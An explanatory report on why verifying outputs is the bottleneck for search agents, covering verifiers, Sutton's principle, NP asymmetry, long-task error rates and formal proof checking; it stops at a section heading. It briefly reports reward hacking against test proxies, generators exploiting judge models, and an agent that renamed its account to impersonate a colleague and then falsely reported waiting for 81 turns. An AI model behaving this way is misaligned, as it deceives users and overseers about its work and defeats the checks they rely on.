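# The verification problem in general-purpose search agents: why judging whether an agent's output is correct is the hard part

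## What is a search agent, and why would it need to check its own work?

A search agent is an AI system that looks for an answer by producing and examining many possibilities, such as attempted solutions, alternative plans, web pages, or runs of a program. With more computing power, it can go through more possibilities and is more likely to have a correct one among them. (Researchers call the computing power used this way test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computing power used to train the model.) But a correct answer is of little use until something picks it out from the wrong ones. The verification problem is the difficulty of doing that reliably. The difficulty is small in a board game or a formal proof. For an agent that takes on whatever its users ask, according to a long-standing view, it is the main obstacle, and harder to overcome than the difficulty of producing good answers.

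### Generating, checking and choosing

HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems that researchers use to test language models, includes an exercise to write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns only the positive ones. A search agent works on this in a loop. A generator, usually a language model, proposes candidates, such as ten versions of the function. A verifier accepts, rejects or scores each candidate, for instance by running it on a few lists and comparing its output with the correct output. The agent then selects one candidate to submit, or repeats the loop if none is good enough.

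Even in programming, an incorrect program can pass its tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines programs that passed HumanEval's tests but were incorrect. One attempt at the positive-numbers exercise converted decimals to whole numbers, so a list containing 3.7 would come back with 3 instead. The original tests used only whole numbers, so the program passed. A longer set of tests that included decimals exposed the error.

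Coverage, also written pass@N, is the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct. Selection is choosing which one to submit. Suppose the generator gets the function right 30% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts include at least one correct function is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An agent that submits one of the ten at random is still right only 30% of the time. How much it improves on that, up to the 97% limit, depends on how well the verifier identifies a correct attempt.

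An agent can select among candidates in several ways. In rejection sampling, it draws candidates until the verifier accepts one. In best-of-N, it draws a fixed number and submits the one with the highest score. In majority voting, it submits the most common answer, without using a separate verifier. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish accepting or rejecting each candidate against a standard from ranking candidates against each other. Ranking always puts some candidate first, even if all ten functions are wrong, whereas a verifier that accepts or rejects can reject them all. In practice, people use "verifier" for both, as this report does.

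"Search" also has its everyday meaning of looking things up on the web, and agents that research a question online search in both senses. Someone might ask for the name of a chemist who was born in a certain town, studied under a certain teacher and later left the field. The agent reads different pages on different runs and returns different names, so, as in the programming exercise, there are several candidates to choose from. *FineVerify* (2026), which describes a method for such tasks, points out that these candidates are often plausible because they meet some of the conditions but not others, and that a vote among runs can favour a wrong name that turns up often. The system in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) sends a verifier back to the web with the same search tools as the original agent, but with instructions to check a given answer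 and say how confident it is in that answer.

### Verifiers and their errors

Quite different things can play the part of the verifier.

| Verifier | How it works | On the positive-numbers function |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Checks every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic | Can confirm a proof that the function meets its specification for all lists |
| Test suite | Runs the candidate on chosen inputs | Catches the 3.7 error only if a test includes a decimal |
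| Reference answer | Compares the candidate with a stored correct answer | Of little use on the program text, since many different programs are correct |
| Judge model | A language model reads the candidate and grades it | May notice the conversion to whole numbers, or may not |
| Rubric | A written list of criteria, which a judge model or a person applies | Helps if one criterion is that numbers stay unchanged |
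| Reward model | A model trained on comparisons or labels gives a numerical score | Gives a score and no reason for it |
| Person | Reads the candidate or tries it out | Reliable on a function this short, but slow |

Checking a single number or name is trivial when there is a reference answer to compare it with. Wei makes this point about competition mathematics with an answer key in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. An agent working on a new question has no reference answer to check against.

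A verifier can err by accepting a wrong candidate or by rejecting a correct one. Its true positive rate is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. An exact verifier has a false positive rate of zero, but only relative to a stated specification. If the specification covers only whole numbers, the flawed function can still be proved correct. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as exact verifiers, and unit tests and judge models as imperfect ones.

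Accepting a wrong function is a worse error for a search agent than rejecting a correct one. An agent that rejects a correct function can draw again, and another correct one will probably pass eventually, but an agent that accepts a wrong function stops and submits it. Drawing more candidates doesn't make an accepted one more likely to be correct, so the share of accepted candidates that are correct limits the agent's success rate however long it searches. This limit is called the precision ceiling.

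A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the user wants, such as a test result or a rubric score. A program that only stored the correct outputs for the lists used in its tests would pass every test but be useless for any other list. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy like this without doing what the user wanted.

### Sutton's verification principle

The argument that an AI system needs to check its own work is older than language models. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn by trial and error from a reward signal), made it in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001). He argued that if a system cannot tell whether it is working properly, a person has to find out and repair it. He turned this into a "verification principle": a system can build and maintain knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself".

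Chess was the main illustration. Many early chess programs contained their programmers' advice on what to play in different kinds of position. As the advice piled up, the rules interfered with each other unexpectedly and the programs became brittle, and they lost out to programs that searched. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked ahead from each possible move through the replies and the replies to those, and selected moves whose resulting trees led to good positions. On Sutton's account, searching the tree verifies the move, so nobody has to tell the machine which moves are good.

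Deep Blue could not search to the end of the game, so it had to score the positions where its search stopped, and it did not verify the function that produced those scores. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine examined 126 million positions a second on average in its longer searches during the 1997 match. The scoring function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, and the team had created or tuned the large majority by hand. Some features were meant to fix particular weaknesses that had shown up in the 1996 match, which Kasparov won. The team judged the search good enough and spent most of the time between the matches on the scoring function. Sutton's description needs only a small correction, because two automated tools did help. One of them revealed that the hand-set weights for pawn shelter were systematically too low, which gives some support for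 mechanical checks.

Sutton's contrasting case was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that assessed and improved its own scoring function. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimates the expected outcome of a position and plays both sides of the game, always choosing the move with the best estimate. After each move, training shifts the earlier estimates towards the newer one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. Over many games, real wins and losses therefore improve the estimates for mid-game positions. After 200,000 games, a network that started with random weights and was given only the raw board position reached roughly the level of Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from recorded expert games. The strongest versions still used some human knowledge, in the form of features Tesauro had designed by hand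 for that earlier program. One of them lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

A chess programmer can at least write down exactly what each move does to the board. Sutton noted that outside games, a planner's beliefs about the consequences of its actions are also uncertain (such as whether a colleague will be in her office or how long the drive to work will take), and that most systems don't check those beliefs either.

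A companion note by Sutton (2001) discusses why checks are so often missing. Verifying a piece of knowledge can take much more than stating it. "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor" is one sentence, but to verify it a robot needs routines for finding the stairs, opening doors and recognising a lunchroom. The procedure for getting there is also separate from the verifier that establishes whether the robot has arrived, so a designer can supply the procedure and leave out the verifier. Sutton illustrates verification with a chair detector. If the detector is trained on pictures, it depends on people to say which objects really are chairs, whereas a robot that can try to sit and measure whether it succeeded can correct its own detector.

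Sutton concluded from this that hand-maintained knowledge stays limited in size, and his slogan for it was "Never program anything bigger than your head". If people have to find the errors and unforeseen interactions, the system cannot grow beyond what they can monitor and understand. He was criticizing projects such as Cyc, a large database of common-sense facts that people enter and maintain.

This argument rests on examples, not an experiment, and its point about size has not held up perfectly. Language models have learned from far more text than any team could enter or monitor, and they did so without verifying it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) grant that training on human data produced very general systems, but they argue that these systems lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves, which TD-Gammon's successors in chess and Go had. The principle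 holds up better as a claim about correct and new knowledge than about how much knowledge a system can contain.

### What "general-purpose" adds

TD-Gammon's results were easy to check because the rules of backgammon determine when a game is over and who has won, and a computer can apply them millions of times. Silver and Sutton describe the step from games to the world as a step from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many seemingly ill-defined ones. A general-purpose agent receives an instruction and some tools, but no equivalent rules for judging whether its output is correct.

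This is easy to miss in the positive-numbers exercise because somebody wrote tests for it. An ordinary user would more likely ask an agent to clean up a file of sensor readings, and might not specify whether to keep zeros or whether a negative reading is an error or a real temperature below zero. The agent has to decide what counts as correct before it can check a candidate, and it can get that decision wrong as easily as it can get the function wrong.

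*VerifierBench* (2026) tests agents in this situation. An agent receives a task's instruction and environment and must write an executable verifier without seeing the reference verifier or the labelled cases. It can check its verifier only against sample solutions it writes itself, some intended to pass and some to fail. If it overlooks decimals, both the verifier and the samples will omit them, so the samples won't reveal the gap. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also treats verification as a general problem across tasks. It uses separate language-model agents to propose, carry out and audit checks, and can abstain when the evidence is insufficient.

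Another option, which Silver and Sutton only sketch, is to build the reward from signals in the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, the system might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. Each of these signals is still a proxy for fitness.

### Why long tasks make it worse

An agent's job is often a chain of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the example of booking a flight, which involves looking up times, baggage rules and reviews for each option, applying discounts, then comparing the options. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, a chain of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, a hundred steps succeed about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a verifier catches nine errors in ten and the agent repairs every error caught, the error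 rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the same hundred steps succeed about 90% of the time.

| Steps | 99% per step, no check | Nine in ten errors caught and repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

The chance of success falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps without the check and 693 with it.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent, that any uncaught error makes the task fail, and that checking uses no extra resources and never spoils a correct step. Sinha and colleagues also assume constant accuracy and no self-correction in their formula, then show how models depart from those assumptions. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, one word per turn, a task that required neither planning nor outside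 knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best model in that experiment, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new ones, so 37% is too optimistic for models that show this effect. Models that reason at length before answering did not show it.

It is unclear whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a realistic task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant failure rate per minute of that human time could explain METR's results, but later concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that METR's curves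 are not enough to settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same falling pattern even if each task had a constant failure rate. Repeated runs of the same tasks are more informative. Zhao's analysis of such runs somewhat favours a rising rate for five frontier models in one release of the data, but only under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In a newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

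Repair can work. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. For every move, the system sampled answers until one led every other by k votes. If each sample is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all wrong samples agree, the right move wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes lets through about one error in a million moves, and a lead of four about one in a hundred million. The method needs steps small enough that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. The researchers divided the puzzle into such steps themselves, but few tasks come already divided this way.

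Agents left to themselves do much worse than nine in ten, at least in the runs that fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something already on record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The percentages should be read with caution because a language model annotated the runs, and a sample of failures excludes every run in which an agent noticed its error and recovered.

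Checking more often does not solve the problem by itself. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that verification at some steps brings no gain and can lead the agent to a worse action. Checking only the final steps of a task, 4% of the total, let the agent resolve 76.6% of its tasks at 1.29 times the cost. Checking at regular intervals brought less benefit.

### Can people do the checking?

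People can and should check much of what agents do today. In the earliest of the November notes, Sutton (2001) asked whether "people or the machine" should be responsible for the correctness of what a system knows. Sutton admitted that it is usually easier for people to fix the errors themselves, but objected that a system that relies on manual tuning cannot grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads.

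Checking by hand is even less practical for a search agent, because the checking grows with the search. At a minute each, a person would need ten minutes to read ten versions of the positive-numbers function and almost seven days without a break to read ten thousand, which a generator can produce easily. Silver and Sutton also worry about quality, because an expert who judges a proposal before anyone has tried it will underrate a strategy whose merit the expert fails to see, and an agent that learns from those ratings cannot get beyond them. They accept human feedback on results, such as a person's opinion of a cake after eating it, because it draws on information that reading the recipe does not provide.

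Still, the scale argument is weaker if people and machines divide the work sensibly. A person can check just the final submission, which takes the same time whether the agent considered ten candidates or ten thousand, but if the submission is wrong, the agent has to start over. Or a person can write the tests once and have a machine apply them to every candidate, as in HumanEval and much as Sutton wanted for robots. How well this scales depends on how much less work it takes to check an answer than to find one.

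## Is checking an answer easier than finding it?

Checking an answer is clearly easier than finding it for some problems, and Sudoku is the standard example. Anyone can check a finished grid by making sure that each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Filling in the grid is harder. A grid with 50 blanks can be filled in 9⁵⁰ ways, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and normally only one is right. Good solvers rule out most of these early, and a computer finishes a newspaper puzzle in a fraction of a second. But as grids get larger, the work of solving them can grow much faster than the work of checking them.

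### Problems with a short certificate

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require, has a name for problems like this. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" is such a question, and its certificate is a completed grid. In symbols, the answer to question x is yes exactly when

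there is some w with |w| ≤ p(|x|) and V(x, w) = 1.

Here w is the certificate, V is the checking procedure, |x| and |w| are the lengths of x and w, and p is a polynomial such as n² or n³. V's running time must also stay below a polynomial in |x|. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer this quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, in which case some answers are harder to find than to check.

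*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a more extreme example, factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this difference.

For problems in NP, recognising a correct answer is the easy part. A search agent could in principle try every possible certificate w and use the verifier V to reject the wrong ones. It would fail only by running out of time, because each extra bit in the certificate doubles the number of candidates. If recognition is the hard part for general-purpose agents, either many of their tasks must lie outside NP or nobody has stated those tasks this precisely.

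### Verifier's law

Wei, an AI researcher, calls the gap between solving and checking "asymmetry of verification". His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
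- Scalability: it is possible to check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions by how good they are.

In 2025, Wei predicted that AI would solve every solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years. His main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the previous decade had the first four, and that AI had solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far. But he also says that a benchmark without those four properties would be unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks, and AI's success on them is weak evidence of how it does on such tasks.

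The law is also about training, which differs from doing a task for a user. A developer can train a model on thousands of competition problems with an answer key, but an agent using the model has no key for a new question.

### Preparing the check in advance

Preparation can make checking much cheaper. Reading ten thousand versions of the positive-numbers function takes almost seven days at a minute each, but if the reader spends an hour writing tests instead and each version takes a second to run, the whole job takes less than four hours. In general, if tests cost F to write and t per candidate to run, they beat reading at a cost of r per candidate once there are more than F / (r − t) candidates, which is about 61 here. (The tests still have to include a decimal.)

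Preparation doesn't always make checking trivial. Wei notes that a list of famous players would help check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but many names would still take work to verify. Tests and answer keys often come from someone who has already solved the problem. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) describes how it builds coding tasks for training Alibaba's Qwen models. It starts from changes that programmers have made to public projects. It keeps a test only if the old code fails it and the repaired code passes, so a user with a new bug can't validate tests this way until the bug has been fixed.

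Sometimes a fast check exists but isn't obvious. Checking a matrix product can take far less work than computing it, if one can accept a tiny chance of error. Under that condition, *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* is wrong to give matrix multiplication as a case where checking takes essentially as much work as solving. To check whether A × B = C for n × n matrices with a method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s, one picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, against n³ for the schoolbook method, and a wrong C passes at most half the time. After 20 rounds with fresh random columns, a wrong C has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing every round. For matrices with a thousand rows, the 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

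### How large is the gap on the web?

Wei's examples of asymmetry include BrowseComp, a collection of questions whose short answers are hard to find online. One question asks for a video game released in 1992. The first game in its series appeared in a famous record book, the third inspired a later sequel, and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. An agent might have to look through many games to find the right one, but once it has a candidate, it can check each clue with a simple search.

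*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* measures this gap by counting how often three models called a search tool to find a candidate answer and how often they called it to verify one. The tasks came from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants.

| Question set | GLM-4.5: solve / verify | K2: solve / verify | Qwen3-2507: solve / verify |
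|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.3 / 18.0 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 32.4 / 11.3 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 48.3 / 9.0 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 |
| GAIA | 17.4 / 10.6 | 6.2 / 5.8 | 9.7 / 7.9 |

Solving takes from 6 to 75 calls, while verifying takes only 6 to 18, so the gap is large mainly when the answer is hard to find. On GAIA, two of the models needed about as many calls to verify an answer as to find it, probably because both tasks involve much the same lookups when the answer is easy. Call counts measure only effort, so a verifier that gave up early would look efficient. They don't measure how often the verdicts were right, although adding the verifiers did raise accuracy.

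The counts also show how much of an agent's effort goes to checking. If each candidate takes effort g to generate and c to check, a proportion p of candidates is correct, and the verifier makes no mistakes, then an agent that draws candidates until one passes uses (g + c) / p effort on average. Checking accounts for c / (g + c) of that effort, which is 19% for GLM-4.5 on BrowseComp and 45% for Qwen3-2507 on GAIA. A better generator raises p and so reduces the total effort, but it doesn't change checking's share unless it also changes the effort each candidate takes.

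### When proposals are cheap

Wei also lists tasks where checking takes longer. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. He cites Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. Proposing a new diet takes one sentence ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

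Wei compares checking a Sudoku grid with finding a correct one, but he compares checking a diet with proposing any diet at all, which is like filling in the grid at random. Finding a diet that is known to work would also take years, because the trial is part of finding it, so the diet is not a counterexample if both cases use the same comparison.

For a search agent, however, the effort of making an unchecked proposal does matter, because its generator produces unchecked proposals. If generating a proposal (g) takes a few seconds and checking it (c) requires a clinical trial, nearly all the effort goes into checking, however good the proposals are.

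### Wentworth and Christiano

John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who research AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), have argued about whether checking an answer is easier in general than finding it. The question matters to them because one plan for alignment is to delegate much of the research to AI systems, which works better if people can tell good research from bad.

Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argued against concluding from P and NP that checking an answer is generally easier than finding it, because NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample was the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it stops.

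Christiano replied that most people's intuition comes from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and people often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He also thought the halting example compared making an easy case with judging a borderline one. Someone who has to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make it twelve inches tall. If they deliver one of 6.0000001 inches, the customer can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Likewise, a customer can send back any program that might not halt.

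This reply suits search agents well, because they lose little by rejecting a correct candidate. An agent can use a verifier that doesn't work on every program, as long as its generator sometimes produces correct programs that are easy to check, such as a positive-numbers function that goes through the list once and stops. The agent can also ask the generator for evidence. One commenter pointed out that it is easy to multiply two primes but very hard to tell whether a large number is the product of two primes. The number is easy to check if the person who made it also provides the primes.

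Wentworth answered that asking again is less promising against an adversary, who will look for candidates that fool both the verifier and the customer. He added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. Christiano thought that a meaningful chance of catching problems was enough for delegation. He granted that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, since an attacker could have hidden a flaw anywhere in the code. But he proposed using the asymmetry again by having AI systems look for flaws and people check their reports, since a correct report of a flaw is easy to check even when the flaw is hard to find. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, applies the same principle to code bases written by AI in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

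Christiano then asked for a counterexample, a security flaw that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had pointed it out. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice such counterexamples if they existed, so not having seen any is weak evidence that there are none. Christiano's argument is stronger here. Some flaws are harder to confirm than others, so one can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, or ten hours, or a hundred. In software, one can also settle a disputed report by carrying out the attack.

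### Showing that nothing is missing

Another participant in the same discussion asked how Christiano's scheme would end. An AI system reports a flaw, someone fixes it, and the system looks for the next one. When the reports stop, either no flaws are left or the system has missed some.

The definition of NP helps explain why this is hard. "This program has a flaw" is true if some input w triggers the flaw, and w serves as the certificate. "This program has no flaw" is true only if V(x, w) = 0 for every w, and there may be no short certificate for that. Questions of this form make up the class co-NP. One commenter gave the example of whether a plan is free of hidden messages, which isn't easy to establish by looking at the plan, even if it's true.

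Research agents face the same difficulty whenever a user asks for everything of some kind, such as all the clinical trials of a drug. Looking up each trial on the list confirms that it exists, but doesn't show whether any trials are missing. As a commenter on Wentworth's post observed, you can always check an exhaustive list by generating it again and comparing the two. So checking takes at most a little more work than finding, but it may take just as much, and a second search with the same blind spots will miss the same trials.

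Running a search twice makes it possible to at least estimate how many results are missing. If one run finds 40 trials, another finds 50, and 32 are on both lists, then the second run found 80% of the first run's trials. If it also found 80% of all trials, there are 50 / 0.8 = 62.5 in total. The two runs together found 58, so four or five are probably missing. This method, which ecologists use to estimate fish populations, assumes that the runs are independent. Two runs of the same model with the same search engine are likely to overlap more than independent runs would, which makes the list look more complete than it is.

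### Is the gap reversing for coding agents?

The Qwen Team argues that checking a coding agent's work is no longer easier than producing it. Models now write complex candidate programs without much difficulty, and verifying them reliably has become the harder problem. The main reason it gives is that a verifier should establish whether the program does what the user intended, but users rarely state their intentions in full, and often can't until they see a program do something they don't want. Tests, rubrics and reward models are all proxies for the user's intention, and training against a proxy tends to widen the gap between the two.

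The paper compares verifiers by how well they scale, how much of the user's intention they capture, and how well they resist manipulation. Unit tests scale well and are fairly hard to manipulate, but they cover only a small part of the intention. Judge models also scale well and capture more of the intention, but a stronger generator learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers do well on everything except scale.

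Some of the team's coding tasks had tests that did not match what the request intended. The instructions for some tasks were only a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions. Some tests checked for things unrelated to the request, or passed only if the output reproduced a typo from the original code. A correct solution could fail such a test, and more searching would not make the result more meaningful.

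"Reversing" is a fair description in that the effort needed to produce a candidate program has fallen much faster than the effort needed to judge one reliably. But checking a program hasn't necessarily become harder than reliably writing a correct one, because a generator that reliably wrote what the user wanted would also have to work out the user's unstated intention, just as a checker does.

### Three questions in one

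Much of the disagreement arises because people use "checking" to mean three different things. It can mean asking whether a candidate answer meets the stated conditions, whether it is the only or best answer that does, or whether those were the right conditions.

| Task | Does it meet the conditions? | Is it the only or best one? | Were they the right conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Check 27 groups of nine digits | A properly made puzzle has only one solution | The rules answer this |
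| The 1992 video game | Search for each clue | Look for other games that fit | Depends on how clear the clues are |
| All trials of a drug | Look up each listed trial | Search again for missing ones | Depends on what counts as a trial |
| Cleaning sensor data | Run tests | Usually unimportant | Only the user knows what a zero means |
| Buying a fridge | Compare its size and price with the limits | Compare it with every other fridge | The buyer may find out years later |

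The case for easy checking is strongest on the first question, and NP is a formal version of it. But people often extend it to the second. Wei's example of a problem with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one, which Google's AlphaEvolve has worked on. An agent can easily check that an arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, so it can tell whether one arrangement beats another. Showing that no smaller hexagon would do is a separate task and may be far harder, though an agent that only has to beat the previous record can ignore it.

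Wentworth's later examples are about the third question. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers how to choose the best fridge for him by his own long-term values. He can't write down a condition that only the best fridge would meet. Even a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was best wouldn't help, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct. In the comments, he describes sitting at a desk and only later noticing a sore neck, because he had unconsciously adjusted to a badly placed screen. He thinks most products have flaws like this, which companies have little reason to fix because buyers don't know to look for them.

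Several readers replied that Wentworth was now attacking a different claim, because verification can be easier than generation without being easy. For example, it is easier to tell that a chair is comfortable than to build one. One reader also thought that the post misdescribed Christiano's views. Wentworth answered that delegation fails if an AI system has even one property that is both essential and hard to verify. That is a good argument about catastrophic risks, but it has less force for an agent that answers questions or repairs code, because the user can often tolerate a flaw and ask for a correction after finding it.

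Finding an answer and checking it may not be separate activities. For example, if an agent asks the user what the zeros in a sensor file mean, it needs the answer both to write the program that processes the file and to test that program.

### Has production outrun checking in science?

AI has made parts of research much faster, so science offers some evidence of what happens when checking doesn't speed up to match. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then only two years to roughly double again, to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the latest month's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast people could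 write papers, and arXiv's volunteers only had to restrain the few submitters who far exceeded it.

On 1 October, arXiv introduced a temporary cap of two submissions per person per month while it improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026) notes that rejected submissions count towards the cap, and objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month. The cap does not limit total submissions, which have continued to grow. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received 42,000 papers in October.

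arXiv's moderators do not referee papers. They mainly make sure that a submission is on topic and recognisably scholarly, which is far less work than establishing that its results are correct. Their difficulties are therefore evidence about volume. Even a light check becomes a bottleneck when people have to carry it out and the number of candidates doubles.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI in Science* that the scientists they surveyed thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% of the 637 respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of that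 time checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A quarter of the average saving is about an hour and three-quarters a week.

These figures suggest that scientists usually spend less time checking AI outputs than they gain from using AI, at least on the tasks for which they choose to use it. They may choose those tasks partly because the outputs are easy to check. The growing backlogs are of hypotheses, which, like Wei's diet example, take little effort to propose and a lot to test. The survey's answers are self-reported, its recruitment through online panels may have favoured frequent AI users, and the researchers did not assess how good the untested hypotheses were, as Codreanu acknowledged in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026).

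Codreanu also told Gamble that researchers in computational fields can propose and test ideas entirely on a computer, while those in physical fields have to do an experiment to check a model's output. If a model predicts what a protein does, a lab has to make the protein and test it in a living system. A mathematical proof needs no lab, and if it is written in a formal language, a computer can check every step.

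## How far does search go when the check is exact?

Lean, the proof checker used for the best-known AI proofs of 2026, is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, which means that if a = 2m and b = 2n for whole numbers m and n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k. A proof can name k = m + n and cite the distributive law, by which 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean confirms that the law has this form and that the resulting equation is the one the theorem needs. Lean would reject a proof that named k = mn, because it would need 2m + 2n = 2mn, which no rule provides.

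### Why more attempts pay off

Serious proofs would be far too long to write this way. People and AI systems instead write commands such as "simplify this expression", which large programs turn into elementary steps. Those programs may have bugs, but a much smaller program, the kernel, checks every elementary step afterwards, so only the kernel has to be right. The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed before it.

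Lean doesn't accept wrong proofs of a formal statement, so every proof it accepts is correct, and an agent's success rate equals its coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 63% after a thousand attempts and 99.3% after five thousand. In practice, attempts by the same model resemble each other, so more attempts help less than these figures suggest, and they don't help at all if the model has no chance of finding a proof.

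The gain is larger when a proof splits into parts. Suppose a theorem needs 100 intermediate results, and a model proves each one half the time. The probability that it proves all of them in one go is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If Lean checks each result and the agent retries only those that fail, the agent needs about 200 attempts on average. The agent still has to choose intermediate results that are true and lead to the theorem.

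An extreme case is the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's Claude produced in 2026. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the task was to turn known mathematics into a form a computer could check. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University that helped build the platform for the project, reports that it took 11 days, 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. The platform tracked which statements depended on which, so many agents could work on them at once.

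Open problems are a harder test. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. In the simplest version of the agent, as The Decoder describes it, a Gemini model writes proof steps, Lean checks them, and any error messages go into the next attempt. This version solved the same nine Erdős problems as the most capable version, but cost more on the hardest of them.

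An exact verifier is especially important when success is rare. AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of the Erdős problems and failed on 344. If its verifier had accepted 5% of wrong proofs, a single wrong attempt at each of those 344 problems would have added about 17 false solutions.

Even a kernel can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a soundness bug, which could let a false theorem through. One precaution is to run the same proof through a second kernel, written independently by other people, so that a wrong proof has to get past both.

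### AlphaEvolve scores its candidates

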